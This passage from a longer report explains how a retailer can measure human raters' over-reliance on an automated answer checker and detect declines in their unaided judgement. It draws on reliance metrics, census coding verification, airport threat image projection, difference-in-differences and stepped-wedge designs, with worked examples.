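All estimates of over-reliance depend on the labels used to decide when the machine is wrong. People who can't see the machine's ratings should make those labels, for the reasons given in the section on benchmarks. Even mostly accurate labels can make these estimates misleading when the machine's mistakes are rare. Suppose the machine mislabels 10% of answers, the experts who make the reference labels independently mislabel 5%, and there are only two possible labels.

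| In 1,000 answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Machine wrong, experts right | 95 |
| Machine right, experts wrong | 45 |
| Apparent machine errors | 140 |

Nearly a third of the machine's apparent errors are actually the experts' errors in the key. A rater who correctly agrees with the machine on those 45 answers therefore seems to be relying on it too much. A second expert should check every answer on which the key and the machine disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree.

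In some settings, the right answer becomes known later, but only for some cases. The Wisconsin judge's decision to require cash bail counts as wrong if the person would have stayed out of trouble without it, but nobody can observe what the person would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still estimate the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the display, even though neither rate is known.

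Suppose the retailer's raters decide whether to send each answer to a customer, and it becomes clear afterwards whether an answer that was sent was good or bad:

| In 1,000 answers | Blind raters | Raters who see the machine's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers sent | 740 | 770 |
| Bad answers sent | 60 | 80 |
| Answers blocked | 200 | 150 |

Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of good answers. Raters who saw the display sent 30 more good answers, so they must have blocked about 30 fewer, even though nobody knows how many of the blocked answers were good. They also sent 20 more bad answers, so the display reduced total mistakes by about 10. This assumes that the display affects customers only through the rater's decision. If customers also saw the machine's verdict, they might judge the answers differently.

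Qualities such as friendliness may have no right answer. The retailer can still measure deference with random shifts, but it can't call the result over-reliance. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used the same principle to study impressions of language models. They randomly assigned 162 people a model to use and a description of a model, which could be better or worse than the one they used.

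Before using the model, people who had read an overly favourable description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an overly unfavourable one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, even though the quality of the work depended on the real model, not the description. The people with favourable descriptions had on average used weaker models, so differences in quality can't explain why they remained more impressed. However, the experiment concerned general impressions, and a displayed score for one answer may have a different effect.

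The retailer can look for harm in subjective ratings by comparing them with those of a large blind panel. If the blind raters disagree with one another about how friendly an answer is, but nearly all the raters who see the machine's score give that same score, the display has hidden a real difference of opinion.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Many studies use a second-look arrangement and count how people respond to advice that contradicts their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this:

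relative AI reliance = first answers corrected after right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = first answers kept despite wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice

Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect rater scores 1 on each. Like the weight of advice, they require the rater to answer before seeing the advice, and they leave out cases where that answer matches the advice.

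In the earlier example, the machine is right on 800 of 1,000 answers, and blind raters are right on 80% of those and 55% of the other 200. Only the machine is right on 160 answers, only the raters are right on 110, and both are wrong on 90. Suppose that raters then see the machine's labels, switch to the correct label on 80 of the 160, and keep their own correct label on 88 of the 110. Relative AI reliance is 50%, relative self-reliance is 80%, and the number of correct labels rises from 750 to 808.

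Studies define over-reliance in different ways, which affects the rate they report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and ten used an older one that counts every wrong machine answer a person ends up with as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Here, the older approach gives a rate of 56%, because raters end up with 112 of the machine's 200 wrong labels. The newer one gives 20%, because raters abandon 22 of the 110 right answers they would have given alone. Blind raters would already have given 90 of the 200 wrong labels, so seeing the machine's labels lowered accuracy on its mistakes by 11 percentage points, an effect that neither rate measures.

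Eight of the reviewed studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched answers. Neither measure shows whether the advice people followed was right. Two studies classified each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. Most of the evidence comes from lay people, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies.

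Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are most useful together. When participants in the hotel-review experiment received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means that when participants disagreed with the advice, they followed it 30% of the time if it was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest that participants were reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, they followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests they were slightly better at telling the two apart.

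Explanations can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with those that only highlighted features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 points. Reporting only the first result would have made the examples look like an improvement.

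Schemmer and colleagues also offer a stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. The result depends on the mix of cases. Their system was right on 86% of reviews in general but on only 50% of those in the experiment, so a team that was right 60% of the time would have passed the test in the experiment but fallen far short of the system's accuracy in ordinary use. The retailer should apply this test only to a sample with the machine's normal error rate, or reweight the results to match that rate.

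People tend to keep their first answer, so second-look measures, in which raters answer before seeing the machine's rating, also don't apply to a pipeline that shows that rating first. If raters normally see the score as soon as an answer opens, the retailer should test that display against blind rating.

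## Detecting a decline in raters' judgement over time

An experiment comparing how raters score with and without seeing the automated rating shows how much they defer to it now. The retailer has to keep testing them without the machine for months to learn whether their own judgement is getting worse. Rating software usually reports figures such as agreement and speed, which come mostly from assisted work and can improve while unaided judgement declines.

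### Figures that look better as judgement gets worse

Suppose the machine labels 90% of answers correctly. At launch, raters copy its label on 20% of answers and judge the rest themselves with 85% accuracy. Six months later, they copy its label on 60% of answers, and their accuracy on the rest has fallen to 80%. Judging an answer takes 60 seconds and copying a label takes 10.

| | At launch | Six months later |
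|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the machine | 82% | 90% |
| Agreement between two raters | 77% | 82% |
| Average time per answer | 50 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Accuracy of submitted labels | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy when raters judge for themselves | 85% | 80% |
| Machine's errors caught | 68% | 32% |

(The calculation assumes two possible labels, and that raters' own mistakes are independent of the machine's and of each other's.)

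The raters now catch fewer than half as many of the machine's errors as they did before, but a manager who looked only at the first four rows would think they had become faster and more consistent without losing accuracy. The accuracy of their labels has not changed because they copy the machine's ratings more often, which raises accuracy by as much as their weaker judgement lowers it.

Agreement can also change when the retailer changes how it counts agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed more with the majority vote of human coders than with individual coders, by 0.08 on average on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. According to the paper, this need not mean more accurate labels, because a majority can overrule a defensible minority reading. If the retailer switched from single ratings to majority votes halfway through the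 year, agreement would probably rise even if nobody's judgement had changed.

Raters' own impressions are also a poor guide to whether their judgement is declining. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* felt more confident with suggestions and rated their helpfulness 1.24 out of 2 on average, but they might have been just as pleased with suggestions that weakened their judgement.

People's performance with a machine's help is also a poor predictor of their performance without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so the gap may reflect existing differences between the groups. But those who used the AI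 were, on average, 0.22 items a minute faster with it than they were later without it.

The difference could be much larger in an organisation that stops providing practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulated organisations that weigh the cost of practice against the harm from missed errors. With the best automated checker, people and machine together caught 99.3% of errors, but people caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed, because the organisation had let their skills lapse. With the weakest checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

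### What survey coders found

Statistics offices faced a similar problem decades before language models. Their clerks turned written answers, such as job descriptions, into code numbers, and other clerks checked the codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) distinguishes dependent verification, in which the checker sees the first clerk's code, from independent verification, in which the checker codes the item without seeing that code.

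A Swedish study of the 1965 census tested dependent verification by having three skilled coders independently recode a sample. In one part of the sample, the original clerks had miscoded 1.6% of people's relationships to the head of the household, and the checkers had corrected 53% of those mistakes. For industry, a harder variable, the clerks had miscoded 14.6% and the checkers had corrected only 34% of the mistakes. These figures probably understate the checkers' performance somewhat, because the study treated the skilled coders' majority answer as correct even in debatable cases.

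Seeing earlier codes can affect experts too. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, examined the coding of US death certificates. An expert who worked independently put the original coders' error rate at 4.27%. Another expert, who could see the codes of the original coder and one checker, put it at 3.05%. Ordinary checkers who saw the original codes put it at 3.67%, but they knew their work would be reviewed, which checkers normally did not expect. If the retailer's experts can see raters' labels when they decide which labels are correct, they may overlook part of a decline.

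Both offices adopted independent verification. According to Lyberg, it finds more errors but costs more, and it tends to reveal a coder's decline rather late. Its majority votes can also be wrong. In Lyberg's example, a diagnosis normally gets code 111, but gets 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who don't know the exception will outvote one who does, and the careful coder gets the blame. In Harris and French's study, when two of three coders agreed on a death certificate, the independent expert still accepted the third coder's answer 23% of the time. The retailer therefore needs experts to settle the correct labels, since its raters could all miss the same refund exception.

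### A monitoring procedure

The retailer can set up its monitoring in this order:

1. Measure unaided accuracy before launch, preferably several times, to see whether raters are still improving with practice. Nobody can recover this baseline once the raters have worked with the machine.
2. Keep a random blind hold-out. With 10,000 answers a month, hiding the machine's rating on 5% gives 500 blind ratings. Experts then label those answers without seeing the rater's label or the machine's.
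3. Repeat a fixed set of expert-checked answers in rotation. Each rater gets a few every month, always blind and mixed in with ordinary work.
4. Choose some raters at random who will never see automated ratings.
5. Record the first and final answer wherever raters get a second look, along with the version of the machine and what was on the screen.
6. Decide in advance what change will trigger action, and what the action will be.

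The hold-out and the fixed set make up for each other's weaknesses. The hold-out reflects current work, but raters' accuracy on it can fall just because customers have started asking harder questions. The fixed set doesn't get harder or easier, but it gradually stops resembling current work, and raters may start to remember it. Lyberg recommended a fixed set of this kind, a "master set", to spot coders whose work was getting worse, although in the 1970 census it was used mainly for training.

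Experts need to check the repeated answers because a rater who changes a label the second time has given only weak evidence of decline. Some Swedish coders gave different codes to more than 10% of cases when they saw them again. In an early labour survey, only 40% of apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and the rest came from coding errors. The retailer should therefore measure raters' accuracy rather than their consistency.

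The software should also spread the blind test answers across each shift, because it would miss a later decline if they all came at the start. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of airport screeners in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

The death-certificate office had a clear rule for when to act. Two other coders independently coded 10% of each batch, and if the original coder's error rate exceeded 5%, a fourth person recoded the whole batch. The retailer also has to allow for repeated testing, because 12 independent monthly tests at the usual 5% significance level would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a fall of a certain size in two consecutive quarters would reduce that risk but delay the response.

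Retraining takes time too, so it should start before accuracy reaches the lowest acceptable level. If accuracy falls by 1 point a month, and the retailer needs two months to detect the fall and two more to retrain people, accuracy has to start at 84% or higher to avoid falling below 80%. Gan and Gan make a similar point about organisations that plan to rebuild skills only after their automated checker fails.

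The action could be modelled on US rules for nuclear reactor operators. As Gan and Gan describe them, operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. They also take an operating test every year. The retailer could likewise require a minimum amount of blind rating and supervise anyone who fails a test. It should also log how much blind rating raters actually do. In 2016, three years after the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots practise manual flying, an auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so.

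### Planted threats in airport luggage

Airports have monitored unaided detection in this way for years, by recording whether screeners notice fake weapons that software projects into X-rays of luggage. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the method's basic principles to psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They also analysed nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose detection rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so planted items can measure a skill that matters in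 real work. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones, so a score on planted items may overstate how many real errors a rater would catch.

A screener had to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. Reaching 90%, which is preferable if the results affect someone's job, took 357 images in the first half-year and 728 in the last. No screener saw that many in the last half-year. If 5% of the answers a rater scores are test answers, the rater must score 2,000 answers to cover 100 test answers. The retailer will therefore find it much easier to detect a decline across a team than in one person.

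Detection rates at the airport rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved through training and experience, or weaker ones may have left. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the planted images, since the airport had to replace only some of them and reported replacing at least 10% a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate approaches 90%, because scores near the maximum no longer distinguish between screeners.

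Raters can also recognise test items that look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 X-ray images with and without the inserted threats. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect was small, but a clumsily written error in a chatbot's answer could be much more obvious.

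The airport's system did not provide a usable false-alarm rate. The retailer should include correct answers in its fixed set, or a rater who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

### Past exposure and present display

To tell stronger trust in the machine from weaker judgement, the retailer can test raters with and without past exposure to it, with the display on and off. Everyone rates comparable new answers, and the blind part comes first so that the test itself doesn't expose the comparison group. Suppose these are the results on answers that the machine labels wrongly:

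| | Display off | Display on |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who have never used the machine | 70% | 55% |
| Raters who have used it for six months | 64% | 45% |

With the display off, past exposure is associated with a loss of 6 points. When the display is turned on, new users lose 15 points and experienced users lose a further 19, so experienced users also defer more to what they see.

The 6-point drop may be temporary, because raters may need time to get used to working alone. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people felt less motivated and more bored when they returned to unaided work after using AI. The retailer should test both groups again after a break of a few weeks, with the display off and a bonus for accuracy. If the experienced users are back at 70%, their loss was temporary. If they are still at 64%, the kinds of mistakes they make can show whether they have lost skill or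 learned the machine's errors.

Both groups should do the same work during the break. Raters who spend it rating without seeing the automated ratings get practice as well as time away from them, so either could explain a recovery. A break spent on unrelated work comes closer to testing the effect of time alone.

A month-long experiment on fake news shows why the timing of the test matters. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. By week 4, accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The researchers warn that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. However, people's accuracy before they used the AI in each session did not clearly change, so the fall may have come from tiredness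 or from having just used the AI. Everyone used the AI, so the experiment also can't show how accuracy would have changed without it.

### Allowing for other changes

Raters' accuracy can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the machine. A difference-in-differences comparison allows for this by subtracting the change among unexposed raters from the change among exposed ones. Suppose their blind accuracy is:

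| | Before launch | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed raters | 85% | 80% | −5 points |
| Unexposed raters | 85% | 84% | −1 point |

The estimated effect of exposure is (80 − 85) − (84 − 85) = −4 points. Both groups share the remaining 1-point decline, perhaps because the answers became harder.

Comparing how exposed and unexposed raters change over time measures the machine's effect only if the two groups would have changed equally without it. Random assignment makes that plausible, and several measurements before launch can show whether the groups were already diverging. Unexposed raters who consult their own chatbots or pick up habits from exposed colleagues will make the effect look too small.

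The comparison can also reveal a loss when accuracy has not fallen, because raters might otherwise have improved. The DeepMind raters' unaided accuracy, for example, rose by more than 7 points between waves. If unexposed raters improve from 85% to 88% while exposed raters stay at 85%, the retailer has lost 3 points of improvement to exposure.

The Polish colonoscopy study had only the equivalent of the table's first row. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes the objection that the study's earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection.

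### How many ratings it takes

By the formula used earlier for planted errors, detecting a fall from 85% to 80% requires

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.825 × 0.175) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² / 0.05² ≈ 905

expert-checked ratings in each period. At 500 blind ratings a month, that takes nearly two months. If experts need three minutes per answer, it also takes about 45 hours of their time per period. A design effect of 1.25, as in the emissions experiment, would raise the number of ratings to about 1,130.

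This is enough for a simple before-and-after comparison, but not for the difference-in-differences estimate. With 905 ratings in each of that table's four cells, the estimated loss of 4 points would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance could explain it. The retailer would need about 2,700 ratings in each cell, again before allowing for clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of 4 points.

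With a fixed set, the experts have few answers to label. If 30 raters in each group rate the same 90 answers, each group supplies 2,700 ratings while the experts label only 90 answers. However, as with planted errors, the result depends heavily on those 90 answers.

### Introducing the machine team by team

A retailer that wants all its raters to use an automated checker eventually can still have a temporary comparison group. Gan and Gan propose introducing the checker to teams in random order, a method known as a stepped-wedge design. Teams still waiting for the checker show how accuracy changes without it. The analysis has to adjust for the calendar month because more teams use the checker in later months, so the effects of other changes over time could be mistaken for the checker's effect.

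The comparison gives the wrong result if it uses teams that already have the machine. Suppose team A starts using the machine in January and loses 1 point of blind accuracy a month for as long as it uses it. Team B starts in July and has lost 2 points by September. Team A has lost another 2 points over the same months, so comparing the two teams' changes gives an estimated effect of zero. The retailer should compare team B with a team that has not started using the machine.

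Teams that work closely together should start seeing the machine's ratings at the same time, so that habits don't spread to teams still waiting. With only a few teams, one unusual team can change the result. The comparison also ends when the last team starts, so the retailer still needs some raters who never see the machine's ratings if it wants to detect slower changes.

Gan and Gan also suggest randomly giving some teams extra practice. If those teams stay accurate while the others decline, lack of practice is a likely cause of the decline, and more practice is a likely remedy. Gan and Gan have not yet run such a study.

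### Other causes of an apparent decline

Routing can lower raters' accuracy without changing their judgement. Suppose raters are right on 90% of easy answers and 70% of hard ones. If a quarter of the answers are hard, the raters' overall accuracy is 85%. If the machine then takes over enough of the easy answers that half of those left for people are hard, the raters' accuracy falls to 80%. In the DeepMind study, unaided majority votes were at least 9 percentage points less accurate on the sentences routed to people than on the full set.

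To avoid this problem, the retailer should draw the hold-out from all incoming answers before routing. It can include more of the hard ones, as long as it records each answer's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calculates that choosing more items of the types whose human ratings the machine predicts poorly can reduce the number of human ratings needed by up to about 13%, but only by about 2% when the types differ less.

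Turnover could cause the same fall. If a quarter of the raters leave and their replacements are right 65% of the time, average accuracy drops from 85% to 80% although nobody's judgement has declined. The retailer would still have a weaker team, but it would need to train the newcomers instead of hiding the machine's ratings from everyone. Tracking the same individuals separates the two causes. However, if the raters who decline most are also the most likely to leave, the results of those who remain will understate the decline, so the analysis should include the leavers' last results.

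Raters who remember test answers or discuss them with colleagues will seem to improve. To detect this, the retailer can replace part of the fixed set each quarter and compare scores on old and new answers. If raters are right on 92% of the old answers and 84% of equally hard new ones, memory may account for up to 8 points of the old score. The retailer can check that the two sets are equally hard by testing newly hired raters, who have seen neither. Airport software tells screeners immediately whether they have missed a planted threat. That helps with training, but the retailer should not reveal the correct labels for answers it plans to use again.

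An update to the machine could also fix its mistake about refunds and introduce one about delivery times. Raters might then unlearn the old mistake and pick up the new one, so their average blind accuracy would stay the same. Comparing their blind accuracy on each type of answer before and after the update would reveal both changes. For tests with the display on, the retailer can keep showing the old version's ratings of the fixed set, so that any change in the results comes from the raters.

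A machine can also get worse without an update, for example when customers begin asking about a new product. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing the machine itself on new, independently checked cases. The blind hold-out already contains such cases with expert labels, so the retailer can run this test at almost no extra cost.
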